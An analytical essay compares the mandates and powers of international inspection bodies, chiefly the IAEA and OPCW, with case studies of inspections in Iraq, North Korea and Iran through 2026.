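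Each side got part of what it wanted. The secretariat kept the concept but standardised the method from 2019, leaving staff less room for personal judgement. Thirteen countries, including Russia, lent experts to help with the technical assessments. According to the IAEA, it had applied the revised method to 45 states by mid-2025, and the expected number of annual field visits stayed the same or fell for almost all of them. This is evidence against the fear that the concept would bring more inspections, but it doesn't address the charge of bias, which concerns where inspectors look rather than how often.

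### Starting an inspection on suspicion

All three bodies have a procedure for investigating suspicions outside their routine work, but they differ in who can start it. The IAEA's Director General can ask for a special inspection without first asking the Board, which Findlay considers a much greater authority than the other secretariats have. The Director General cannot compel access, however, because under INFCIRC/153 inspectors obtain the extra access "in agreement with the State". If the state refuses, the dispute can go to arbitrators, or the Board can demand immediate action in an urgent case.

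Any OPCW member can request a challenge inspection of another. The secretariat goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council (31 of 41 members) vote to stop it, so the accused government has to win the votes to block an inspection. Under the test-ban treaty, staff may begin preparing when a member requests an inspection, but it can proceed only if that treaty's own Executive Council votes for it, which puts the burden on the accuser. Findlay calls these the red-light and green-light procedures, respectively.

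States and secretariats have hardly used any of these powers. The IAEA has carried out one special inspection, in Romania, at the government's invitation. A Director General has requested one only once, in 1993, and North Korea refused. No OPCW member called for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, and no one can use the test-ban procedure until that treaty enters into force. By contrast, the IAEA made nearly 3,000 verification visits in 2025 and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

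Governments have made little or no use of the OPCW's challenge inspections, although the written procedure is the hardest to block and might have been expected to see the most use. They may have avoided it because an accuser has to reveal what it knows, and may expose an intelligence source or provoke a retaliatory request. The threat of a challenge inspection may also deter violators so well that nobody needs one. The lack of cases fits either explanation. Findlay thinks North Korea's refusal added to an existing reluctance at the IAEA to use special inspections.

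A state can also stop ordinary inspections while inspectors still have the legal right to carry them out. In June 2026 the Agency reported that it could exercise its rights in Iran only at the Bushehr power plant (IAEA, 2026), although Iran's safeguards agreement remained in force. A comparison of the legal texts alone would not show this loss of access.

### Influence without new powers

Findlay argues that a secretariat can gain influence within its mandate through technical excellence and skilful leadership. His best example is Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General when Iraq's programme came to light. Blix quickly proposed changes instead of defending the system that had missed the programme. He gave the Board a list of improvements the Agency could make under its existing powers and a two-year programme for the rest, and he got them through before opponents had recovered. Amano later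 raised money to modernise the Agency's laboratories near Vienna, and the OPCW widened the geographical spread of its partner laboratories to ease suspicions of political bias.

Inspection bodies also gain influence from their expertise. Most CTBTO members choose not to receive all of its sensor data because they could not analyse it, so they depend on the secretariat to interpret it. Findlay worries that the three bodies undermine this advantage by making most staff leave after about seven years.

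The same argument explains why a body may achieve less than its mandate allows. According to Findlay, IAEA inspectors before 1991 worked in a box-ticking culture that discouraged curiosity. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, the IAEA's leaders concentrated on assessing long-term effects while member states demanded immediate information and help.

A lack of political support limits what an inspection body can achieve, however skilled it is. José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, lost his post in 2002, a year into his second term, though an international tribunal later ruled in his favour. Findlay concludes that no secretariat can risk losing the complete confidence of a major power.

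Findlay's examples show that an inspection body's written powers are a poor predictor of its performance. The years of neglect before 1991 are especially strong evidence, because the Agency was failing to use authority it already had. The examples are weaker evidence of how much leadership can achieve. Blix acted just after governments had been badly frightened, and a mediocre Director General might also have won reforms that year. Part of his success was the Additional Protocol, which changed the Agency's mandate.

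### Four programmes inside one agency

The IAEA's programmes share a Director General, a Board and a membership, but *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?* (Hibbs, 2017) explains that their legal foundations differ. Nuclear safeguards rest on binding agreements, which restrict what the secretariat can do but give it considerable autonomy within those restrictions. The agreements have also made members more willing to fund safeguards through the regular budget.

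The IAEA's safety standards are advisory. Its Statute makes it responsible for setting them, and its founders expected inspectors to check that reactors complied, but the Agency gave up that aim in the 1970s. It had sought to make the standards binding as early as the 1960s, but the Board has never agreed. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which left the Soviet Union with little political leverage, states adopted several conventions. But the later Convention on Nuclear Safety made the IAEA its secretariat without giving it any power to write rules or verify compliance. After Fukushima, the IAEA secretariat proposed that states formally commit themselves to hosting safety reviews, but powerful states defeated the proposal.

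Governments had reasons for this beyond guarding their sovereignty. A binding minimum standard might be hard to raise later, and an international regulator could blur the principle that each state is responsible for its own plants. But voluntary reviews have become difficult to refuse. The governments of Western reactor vendors urge countries new to nuclear power to host them, and if a country declines, its own public may suspect it has something to hide. Concern for reputation has thus given safety reviewers access that the Board would not make compulsory.

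The Statute does not mention nuclear security, which means protecting materials and plants against theft and sabotage. The Agency took it up anyway and expanded this work after the collapse of the Soviet Union and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many developing countries resisted the expansion. The programme still depends too heavily on voluntary contributions, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026).

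Most members joined mainly for technical cooperation, which helps them use nuclear methods in medicine, farming and energy. It gives poorer countries a stake in an organisation whose inspections mainly serve other states' security. Critics see a conflict between promoting nuclear energy and policing it. Hibbs is unconvinced, and recalls an East African delegate who arrived at an Agency seminar planning a reactor in ten years and left thinking it would take thirty. But the two roles did conflict when Iran sought help with its Arak reactor after the Agency had found the country in breach of its safeguards obligations, and members argued over whether to provide it. In 1979 the Board required recipients to promise that assisted projects would be peaceful, and a few states gave up future assistance on principle.

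The programme with the strongest legal foundation also had the steadiest support. Fewer other differences affect this comparison than one between separate organisations, but the programmes still deal with different subjects. States may have made safeguards binding and funded them because they feared the spread of nuclear weapons more than an accident abroad. Resistance to broader powers came from powerful states as well as smaller ones, since powerful states blocked the safety reviews.

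Soon after the NPT took effect in 1970, richer and poorer members agreed to link growth in the safeguards budget to growth in the assistance fund, a compromise that some participants thought cynical. By the time budgets froze in 1994, annual spending on safeguards had risen from $1.2 million to about $100 million, and the assistance fund from about $5 million to about $50 million. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) assigns €171 million to verification for 2026, 39 per cent of the operational regular budget, with about €92 million expected for core assistance projects. A government that wants more inspectors may therefore also have to pay for more assistance, such as cancer clinics, which makes inspection more expensive but widens support for it.

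That budget had no allowance for inflation, even though the amount of material under safeguards was at a record high. In June 2026 the Director General warned that the Agency could cover its operations only until mid-August, according to the European Union's *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026). More than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not paid their dues for the year. The Agency was still working in November, but a shortage on this scale threatens even the inspections it is legally required to carry out. Members can weaken a broad mandate by paying late, even unintentionally, without amending a treaty or casting a vote.

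## Iraq under three different inspection mandates

Iraq offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison of mandates. It came under three inspection regimes with different powers, and after the American-led invasion of 2003, investigators could search the country, read its files and question its leaders. The comparison is imperfect because the regimes also differed in their staff, the force behind them and how much Iraq had to hide.

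### Routine safeguards, to 1991

Iraq had joined the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities, and a British minister told Parliament that their reports showed no significant diversion of the material there (Hansard, 1991). These reports gave false assurance, because Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme for a decade.

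Much of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme was close to the places inspectors visited. Baute (2004), who directed the IAEA's Iraq office, writes in *Timeline Iraq* that Iraq did most of its clandestine work in undeclared buildings at its Tuwaitha research centre. He argues that the access inspectors later gained under the Additional Protocol would have prevented this. According to a British assessment quoted by the UK's official Iraq Inquiry into the 2003 war, Iraq could have built its first bomb by 1993 if the 1991 Gulf War had not interrupted the work. Before that war, officials had thought it would take two years longer, so national intelligence services had underestimated the programme too.

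Better access alone would not have been enough, because inspectors also needed a reason to visit a particular site. American aircraft bombed a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim on the third night of the war, and it turned out to be a major undeclared producer of uranium concentrate. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023), a former deputy leader of the IAEA's inspections in Iraq, writes that the United States knew about the plant but the IAEA did not.

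The European press had often discussed Iraq's work on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, but the Agency had no centrifuge experts and made little use of outside information. Pursuit's *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* describes a "cultural drift" in the Agency's approach to undeclared material. Baute blames the wider international community, which assumed that NPT members would keep their promises. The failure therefore came from limited access and limited information, and from habits that made both worse.

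### Access anywhere, 1991 to 1998

Security Council resolution 687, adopted in April 1991, set the terms of the ceasefire, which required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. The Council created UNSCOM to deal with everything except the nuclear programme, which it assigned to the IAEA's Director General. He formed an Action Team outside the Agency's normal structure. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first head, explains in SIPRI's *The United Nations Special Commission and the Iraq Action Team* that the Council thought the Agency's Board and General Conference unsuited to coercive inspections. The Council also let UNSCOM decide which undeclared sites the nuclear inspectors could enter.

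Formally, inspectors could go anywhere at any time and question anyone, and Iraq had no say over their nationality or equipment. But they had to respect Iraq's sovereignty, and Iraq disputed visits to "sensitive sites", security offices and presidential palaces. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, which reviews the work of UNMOVIC and the earlier Iraq commission, concludes that a specific mandate, adjusted as circumstances change, is better than a vague one that both sides can exploit.

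Iraq's first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and listed only what the IAEA already knew. Inspectors soon went looking for equipment that Iraq had used to enrich uranium with electromagnets. While guards held them at the front gate of a military camp, a convoy took the equipment out the back, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots, according to FAS. In September 1991 a team made up mostly of Americans raided two office buildings before dawn. After the second raid the inspectors refused to surrender the documents they had seized, and Iraqi forces held the team in a car park for several days. The inspectors had already smuggled out two progress reports that explicitly described the bomb programme.

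By early 1994 Iraq had no weapon-usable nuclear material left, and the Action Team had destroyed the specialised equipment and buildings. An UNSCOM team spent about three years destroying chemical weapons and agents. Inspectors feared that the Council would soon end the mission, so they worked fast and destroyed some equipment before anyone had examined it properly.

UNSCOM made slower progress on biological weapons. Iraq declared no such programme, and UNSCOM assigned fewer people to it because chemical weapons and missiles offered quicker results. Between 1992 and 1994, while inspectors were in the country, Iraq greatly enlarged its biological weapons plant at Al Hakam, using research on biopesticides and protein as a cover. UNSCOM eventually gathered enough evidence to force some admissions from Iraq, and the plant's equipment and buildings were destroyed under UN supervision in 1996.

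Inspectors also needed luck. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Expecting him to talk, Iraq handed over large quantities of documents and let the nuclear inspectors meet all the relevant staff instead of offering a spokesperson, as it had tended to do before. Baute maintains that the Action Team had broadly uncovered the nuclear programme before then. Even so, the inspectors had not obtained these documents in four years of unlimited legal access, and Iraq released them within weeks of the defection.

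Iraq had made its own position worse in the summer of 1991 by secretly destroying many weapons along with the records. When it later admitted this, inspectors had to dig in the desert for fragments, and they had little reason to believe a government that had lied to them repeatedly. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes how new admissions made the Council less likely to lift economic sanctions, while continued denial kept the sanctions in place.

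### Borrowed staff and the espionage affair

UNSCOM began without a formal budget. National governments lent and paid almost all its staff, and the United States supplied a U-2 surveillance aircraft. In Bahrain, intelligence specialists from several coalition countries briefed inspectors on their way into Iraq and debriefed them on the way out. Some American and British inspectors learned exactly what to look for and where.

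This help made the inspections much more effective. Almost all the centrifuge inspectors came from outside the IAEA, mainly from Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. They had followed Iraq's purchases for years and arrived with the serial numbers of machines that suppliers had delivered. But the arrangement also gave a few governments a presence inside a UN body, and at least one of them used it for its own purposes.

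In one of two operations that the press exposed in early 1999, inspectors carried commercial receivers that recorded the coded radio traffic of Saddam's innermost security forces, and analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States interpreted the recordings (Lippman and Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*). UNSCOM co-operated because it wanted to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons. American officials acknowledged receiving intelligence but called it a by-product of the inspectors' mission, according to Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*.

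The second operation is harder to defend because it had nothing to do with UNSCOM's mandate. Gellman (1999) reported that American intelligence services had placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in the inspection teams for three years without UNSCOM's knowledge. Technicians hid antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, and used the antennas to intercept communications between Iraqi military commanders. Ekéus, his successor Richard Butler and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan all denied knowing about the operation, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*.

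Inspections had already stopped by the time of the disclosures. Iraq ceased co-operating in October 1998, and UNSCOM withdrew its inspectors in December, shortly before four days of American and British air strikes. But Iraq had been accusing UNSCOM of spying for years, and the disclosures partly confirmed this. The Arms Control Association wrote at the time that the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility.

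UNSCOM's findings held up better than its reputation. In March 1999 a UN panel chaired by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim reported that the inspections had eliminated "the bulk" of Iraq's banned programmes, though critical gaps remained, especially on biological weapons. It recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible. The panel was hardly independent, since 14 of its 20 members came from UNSCOM or the IAEA, but evidence found after the 2003 invasion largely supported its assessment.

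### UNMOVIC and the return to Iraq

In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC under resolution 1284, with France, Russia and China abstaining. Hans Blix, the former IAEA Director General, headed the new commission. UNMOVIC employed its own staff on UN contracts, bought commercial satellite images and trained a reserve of inspectors from more than 50 countries. It could receive intelligence from governments but, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, could not share classified information with their intelligence agencies. The change in staffing meant some loss of expertise, since many governments had lent UNSCOM their best experts, at least in its early years. UNMOVIC kept about a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff.

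For nearly three years after UNMOVIC received its mandate, Iraq refused to let it in. Resolution 1441, which the Council adopted unanimously on 8 November 2002, demanded immediate and unconditional access, including to presidential sites. Inspections began on 27 November, while American forces were gathering in the region.

By 18 March 2003 UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which no inspector had visited before. The sites included palaces, Republican Guard bases and private homes. The IAEA had made 247 inspections at 147 sites, according to a *Newsweek* article that the Agency reprinted alongside Baute's account.

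On 7 March the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that his inspectors had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, but that they needed more time to finish. UNMOVIC found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, but it still had questions about what had happened to the old ones and did not declare Iraq disarmed. The UN also banned Iraq's Al Samud II missile after consulting a panel of experts. Iraq had begun destroying the missiles when the inspectors left.

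### The record after the invasion

The US Defense Secretary and the director of the CIA set up the Iraq Survey Group, a force of about 1,600 people including support staff, to find the weapons. Charles Duelfer, its second leader, writes in *Finding the Truth* that its teams searched suspected sites, worked through captured documents and interviewed hundreds of Iraqis, including Saddam. The group published its main report in September 2004. The table compares the inspectors' position in each field with the findings in *Regime Strategic Intent* and the report's other chapters.

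| Field | Inspectors' position before the war | Survey Group's conclusion | Found only after the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Programme dismantled; no sign of revival | Programme ended in 1991; no concerted effort to restart it | Enrichment documents and technology that scientists had kept |
| Chemical | Declared weapons destroyed; questions about the rest | Iraq secretly destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991 and did not resume production | Secret intelligence-service laboratories that tested poisons; a few old munitions |
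| Biological | Main plant destroyed; large gaps in Iraq's account | Weapons apparently destroyed in 1991 and 1992; programme abandoned around 1996 | Seed stocks that an official had kept |
| Missiles | Al Samud II banned | No Scud-type missiles kept after 1991 | Designs for ballistic missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 km |

These conclusions are more credible because the governments that paid for the search had gone to war expecting the opposite. The evidence was still incomplete, since looters had stripped many sites and detainees who feared prosecution had reason to keep quiet. Duelfer had been UNSCOM's deputy chairman, and his predecessor, David Kay, had led nuclear inspections in 1991. Both men therefore knew the subject well but also had some stake in how the inspectors' record looked.

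Ekéus reads the Survey Group's report as confirming that by 1997 the inspectors had identified and destroyed every banned item. But the Survey Group found that Iraq itself had destroyed much of its arsenal out of the inspectors' sight, and the group could not fully document what had happened to the bulk biological agent. Still, everything the inspectors overlooked after 1991 was minor compared with the nuclear programme that routine safeguards had missed.

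The Survey Group also found some evidence that inspections had deterred Iraq. After inspectors left in 1998, Iraq sped up its missile work and authorised designs that exceeded the 150-kilometre limit. Hussein Kamel and other senior Iraqis had told UN officials that the inspections discouraged them from restarting banned work. The missile work may instead have sped up because the UN's oil-for-food programme, which began in late 1996, had revived Iraq's finances. Saddam's first aim was to have sanctions lifted, which also helps to explain Iraq's restraint in the other weapons fields.

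### How much did the broader mandate matter?

The contrast between the first two regimes is the strongest evidence for broad access. Inspectors confined to declared facilities missed a weapons programme, and within months of gaining the right to go anywhere they had exposed much of it. But by then Iraq had also lost a war, and governments had begun sharing intelligence and lending specialists. The effect of access is clearest at Tuwaitha, while at Al Qaim and in the hunt for centrifuges, information mattered at least as much as access.

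The third regime's accurate results are weaker evidence for its mandate than they seem. Iraq had no stockpiles to find by 2002, so UNMOVIC and the IAEA showed mainly that they could avoid a false alarm under great pressure. Whether a body with its own staff and strict limits on sharing intelligence could have uncovered Iraq's 1991 programme remains untested. Independence alone does not explain their success either, since they relied on years of records that UNSCOM and the Action Team had gathered with borrowed staff.

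The threat of force did more than legal wording to get inspectors into Iraq. Resolution 1284 gave UNMOVIC a substantial mandate in 1999, but Iraq ignored it until an army was assembling nearby. UNMOVIC's review says that inspections of this kind need military, economic and political pressure from a united Security Council, and that Iraq exploited every division among the Council's members. It also says that future inspectors are unlikely to receive the same powers.

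Inspectors can manage with much weaker powers when a government wants outsiders to believe it. South Africa secretly dismantled its nuclear weapons and invited the IAEA to check in 1993, and Libya gave up a failing programme ten years later. Kelley notes that neither case involved a Security Council mandate. According to UNMOVIC's review, other states accepted both countries' declarations. Broad powers of entry matter most when a government resists, but that is also when inspectors are least able to use them without outside force.

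Iraq's obstruction fits more than one theory. In 1991 it was plainly hiding weapons work. After 1995 it still acted as if it had something to hide, even though Saddam had ordered full co-operation and, as the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma* recounts, the weapons were gone. Coe and Vaynman's theory that inspectors threaten secrets unrelated to the treaty may explain part of this behaviour. The eavesdropping showed that Iraq's fear for its security services was reasonable. Outsiders who took every obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons were therefore drawing too strong a conclusion.

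### The invasion

US officials had largely made up their minds about Iraq's weapons before the inspectors returned. In September 2002 the Pentagon sponsored a conference at which former UNSCOM inspectors discussed how to hunt for them, and in October the US intelligence agencies hurriedly produced an estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. According to Duelfer, American analysts had depended on UN inspectors' data during the 1990s and had built few independent sources, so they had little information to work with after 1998. Some supporters of a hard line also thought that inspections had already failed. The Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq* argued before the war that Iraqi deception had thwarted UNSCOM.

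The Iraq Inquiry found that after the shock of 1991, British intelligence assessments tended to assume the worst about Iraq's capabilities. The false clearance of the 1980s thus made it harder for inspectors to persuade officials in 2003, when the inspectors were right. Baute thinks the Agency also did too little to publicise its work. Its 1997 account of the dismantled nuclear programme was thorough but dull, and few policymakers remembered it five years later.

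In early 2003 the IAEA obtained records from Iraqi trading companies that weakened Western claims of an active nuclear programme. Kelley writes that the records were not enough to stop the move towards war. The United States and Britain invaded within two weeks of ElBaradei's statement to the Council.

Whether any report could have prevented the invasion depends on why the United States went to war. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides historians into two schools. One holds that the Bush administration mainly feared Iraq's supposed weapons and links to terrorists, while the other holds that it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the first school is right, a few more months of inspections might have changed some minds, since ElBaradei had asked for more time and UNMOVIC still had open questions. If the second is right, the invasion would probably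 have gone ahead even if the inspectors had answered every question.

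## North Korea and Iran: nuclear inspectors and the limits of access

After Iraq's military defeat, the Security Council gave inspectors access to places they could not enter under the country's safeguards agreement. The IAEA had weaker backing in North Korea and Iran, and both governments found that they could stop an inspection by refusing it.

### North Korea, 1992 to 1993

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but brought its safeguards agreement into force only in April 1992. It then declared that in one operation in 1990 it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, far less than a bomb needs. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and operators separate it by dissolving the used fuel, a step called reprocessing.

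Inspectors wiped surfaces at the Yongbyon nuclear centre with cloths and had the cloths analysed. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium, and reprocessing removes any americium already there, so the amount that has built up since shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples pointed to several separations between 1989 and 1991. The plutonium North Korea presented also did not match the waste that supposedly came from the same operation. The inspectors concluded that North Korea had made more plutonium than it declared, but could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

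Inspectors could have answered that question by analysing waste from earlier operations. American satellite photographs showed two places at Yongbyon that seemed to hold such waste, and signs of an attempt to disguise them. North Korea called them military sites unconnected with its nuclear work. In February 1993 Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, formally requested a special inspection, and his staff showed the photographs to the Board. North Korea refused and accused the Agency of serving the United States.

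On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave the required three months' notice that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and referred it to the Security Council, with China and Libya voting against. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. After talks with Washington, North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect.

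In 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that kept inspectors from working out how much plutonium it had produced. That October it agreed with the United States to freeze the reactor and the reprocessing plant in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze, but the agreement put off the question of access to the waste sites for years. The agreement collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

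The secretariat's technical work looks good in retrospect. Within months, and with access mainly to declared buildings, the secretariat caught a false declaration of a kind it had missed in Iraq. North Korea's later bomb tests make it very unlikely that this finding was a false alarm, though they do not show how much plutonium the country had separated by 1992. The special inspection, the Agency's strongest legal tool, failed the first time a Director General tried to use it against a government's will. A bilateral agreement then gave inspectors less access than Blix had requested, but it stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years.

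### Iran's undeclared plants and the first referral

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed two undeclared nuclear sites, an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz and a heavy-water project at Arak. Iran could argue that it had not yet needed to declare Natanz, because the original reporting rule, known as Code 3.1, normally gave a state until 180 days before nuclear material arrived at a new plant to describe its design. In 2003 Iran accepted a modified rule that requires this information as soon as a government decides to build.

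Inspectors established that Iran had imported uranium in 1991 and later used some of it in enrichment experiments without telling the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under European pressure, Iran suspended enrichment. In December 2003 it signed an Additional Protocol, which it applied provisionally but did not ratify.

The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. Russia and China voted for the referral. When Iran continued the activities the Council had told it to halt, the Council imposed sanctions in a series of resolutions (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Iran responded to the referral by ceasing to apply the Additional Protocol. The inspectors therefore had to verify more, including a ban on enrichment, with access to fewer places.

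### May inspectors investigate weapons work without nuclear material?

In 2005 American officials showed the IAEA a set of documents, reportedly from an Iranian laptop, that described high-explosive tests and a redesigned missile warhead. A country can do such work without uranium or plutonium, and governments disagreed over whether the IAEA had the authority to ask about it.

Iran cited the "exclusive purpose" clause in its safeguards agreement to argue that inspectors may follow only nuclear material. The NPT forbids Iran to make a bomb, but no clause gives the IAEA authority to monitor every step towards one, so any answers Iran gave about detonators or warheads were voluntary. Iran also called the documents forgeries. The secretariat conceded part of the legal argument in 2005, when it told the Board that its authority to pursue weapons-related activity was limited without a link to nuclear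 material.

The opposing argument rests on the Agency's duty to establish that a state has declared all its nuclear material. A government designing a warhead has a reason to hide material for it, so evidence of the design work is directly relevant to whether the declaration is complete. The Security Council can also impose duties that a safeguards agreement does not contain, and Western governments could point to its resolution 1929 of 2010, which required Iran to give the Agency access to sites, people and documents connected with possible military work.

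Iran has the better argument about what inspectors can demand under its safeguards agreement alone, but its opponents are more persuasive about what inspectors may consider when deciding where to look and how confident to be in their conclusions. UN Security Council Resolution 1929 should have made up for the agreement's limits by requiring Iran to open any site inspectors asked to visit, but Iran rejected the Council's resolutions and kept inspectors out of its Parchin military site for several years.

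In December 2015 the secretariat concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a bomb until the end of 2003. Some activities continued later, but it found no credible sign of any after 2009. The Board then closed the item, and Iran has since treated the subject as finished. Press TV (2025), an Iranian state broadcaster, reported that deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi said Security Council resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal, had ended all accusations about past activities.

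Paragraph 7 of Security Council resolution 2231, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), terminated the Council's earlier resolutions on Iran but did not cancel Iran's safeguards agreement. That agreement dates from 1974 and obliges Iran to account for any nuclear material inspectors find later.

### What the 2015 deal added

Under the 2015 deal (the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action), Iran limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent and applied the Additional Protocol again from January 2016. It also let inspectors monitor uranium mines and the workshops that made centrifuge parts. A new centrifuge contains no nuclear material, so ordinary safeguards do not track it from the workshop. If inspectors count the machines as Iran makes them, they may notice when some go to a secret plant.

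Iran also promised in the deal not to carry out listed weapons-related activities, such as computer modelling of nuclear explosions. Russia later disputed that the IAEA had a mandate to check that promise, so the earlier argument over the agency's mandate continued under the deal.

The United States left the deal in May 2018, although the Agency had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran began exceeding them the following year. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, the modified Code 3.1 and the deal's extra monitoring measures. It later removed the Agency's monitoring equipment, and inspectors lost track of centrifuge production, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

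| Period | Inspectors' access in Iran |
|---|---|
| To 2003 | Declared sites; late notice of new plants |
| 2003 to 2006 | Additional Protocol, applied provisionally |
| 2006 to 2015 | Declared sites; wider duties under Security Council resolutions, which Iran rejected |
| 2016 to 2021 | Additional Protocol, plus mines and centrifuge workshops |
| 2021 to June 2025 | Declared sites only |
| After June 2025 | Some undamaged sites; only the Bushehr power plant after February 2026 |

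The years of broad access produced the most consequential evidence. In 2018 Israeli agents stole a large archive of Iran's nuclear documents, and Israel publicly identified a warehouse at Turquzabad as a storage site. Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors visited Turquzabad and two other undeclared locations, Varamin and Marivan, in 2019 and 2020. Grossi told the Board that they found man-made uranium particles at all three (IAEA, 2025). A rival state's spies supplied at least part of the lead, but the protocol's right of entry allowed the Agency to collect its own samples. Without it, the Agency would probably have had to rely on Israel's claims.

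### The finding of June 2025

In November 2024 the Board asked Grossi for a full assessment of the unresolved questions. His report of 31 May 2025, summarised in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), concluded that the sites at Varamin, Turquzabad and Lavisan-Shian had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran had not given technically credible explanations for what inspectors found. The secretariat also wrote that it had no credible indications that such a programme was still under way, a qualification often missing from later arguments.

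The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) called for a referral. In its official reply, Iran said its security authorities had found further clues that sabotage or a malicious act had contaminated the locations. It added that the NPT does not prohibit enrichment to 60 per cent, which is correct because the treaty sets no ceiling. The sabotage claim helps Iran less than it may seem to, because in making it Iran accepts that the contamination was real and disputes only its origin.

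On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failures since 2019 to co-operate over undeclared material and activities constituted non-compliance. It also found that the Agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion of nuclear material". Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, according to the German broadcaster DW. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site. Inspectors were due to visit a newly declared plant at Isfahan on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that day. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June.

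### Suspended co-operation and a disputed mandate

The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending co-operation. Grossi replied that no government can suspend a safeguards agreement, and he has repeated this in every dispute since.

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on 9 September 2025 on procedures for resuming inspections. By November inspectors had visited almost all the undamaged nuclear facilities in Iran but none of the bombed ones, according to the IAEA (2025). Iran had also not submitted the report it owed on the damaged plants and their uranium.

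Britain, France and Germany used snapback, a procedure in resolution 2231, to bring back the older UN sanctions on Iran. If a party to the nuclear deal complained of serious non-performance, the older resolutions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Resolution 2231 was due to expire in October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption. In the United Nations' *10,001st Meeting*, a delegate who opposed an alternative draft warned that it would have "permanently terminated" six of the older resolutions. Western governments say all six have applied again since 28 September 2025. Iran, Russia and China say that the European states had broken the deal themselves and lost the right to use snapback, and that the resolutions have therefore lapsed for good.

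If the six Security Council resolutions on Iran are in force, the IAEA must verify that Iran has suspended all enrichment and report to the Council. If they are not, the IAEA has only the safeguards agreement, which permits enrichment. On 20 November 2025 the IAEA Board took the Western side, asking Director General Rafael Grossi to report under the resolutions and to include the size and location of the uranium stockpile. The United States said in its *U.S. Statement* (2025) that Grossi needed a "clear and comprehensive mandate". Britain, France, Germany and the United States, known as the Quad, maintained in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025) that the decision created no new obligations for Iran.

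China, Niger and Russia voted against the resolution. Iran told Grossi the same day that the Cairo agreement was over. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) notes that Iran had earlier declared the agreement void without formally notifying the Agency. The following June, Russia's representative in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, still called both the agenda item and Grossi's report legally invalid (*Statement by Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation*, Ulyanov, 2026).

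The Board's vote settles the matter for the secretariat, whose staff cannot decide for themselves which Security Council resolutions are in force. But the vote has expanded what the Agency reports on without giving it any access in practice. Its reports now list more things it cannot verify, and two permanent members of the Council reject the legal basis for including them. The broader mandate is likely to make the Agency somewhat less credible to Iran's supporters without making it much more effective.

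### War and the second referral

On 29 January 2026 the IAEA warned Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that no declared nuclear material had been diverted. Iran replied that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). In February the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic in commercial satellite images of the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. It asked to visit, and Iran said the site had been the target of an illegal attack.

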